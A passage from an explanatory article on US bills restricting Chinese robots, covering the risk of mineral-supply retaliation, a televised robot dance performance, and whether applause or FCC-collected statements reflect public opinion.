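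Restrictions could also provoke retaliation. The Washington Times reported that China controls roughly 89 percent of the critical minerals used in advanced robots, and Fiorillo warned Congress that Beijing might restrict supplies to American robot makers. Neither bill restricts parts, which limits the immediate damage to American factories, but a robot made in Massachusetts may still depend on Chinese suppliers.

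### Applause on American television

The day before Moolenaar introduced the GUARD Act, American viewers saw eight of the robots dance on *America's Got Talent*. Chow reported that the studio audience gave them a standing ovation and all four judges voted them through to the next round. Simon Cowell, usually the harshest judge, called the act "nuts, but brilliant". The previous season averaged nearly six million viewers an episode. Analysts told Chow that the appearance could help Americans accept Chinese robots.

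They may be right, and a popular product is harder for a politician to ban. But the audience was judging a dance, and people can enjoy watching a G1 on television without wanting one in the local hospital, just as they can use a Chinese phone app and support keeping it off soldiers' phones. Two days after its decision, the FCC (2026) published a collection of statements and wrote in the headline that "stakeholders" had applauded the decision. Those statements are no better a guide to public opinion than a studio audience's applause.
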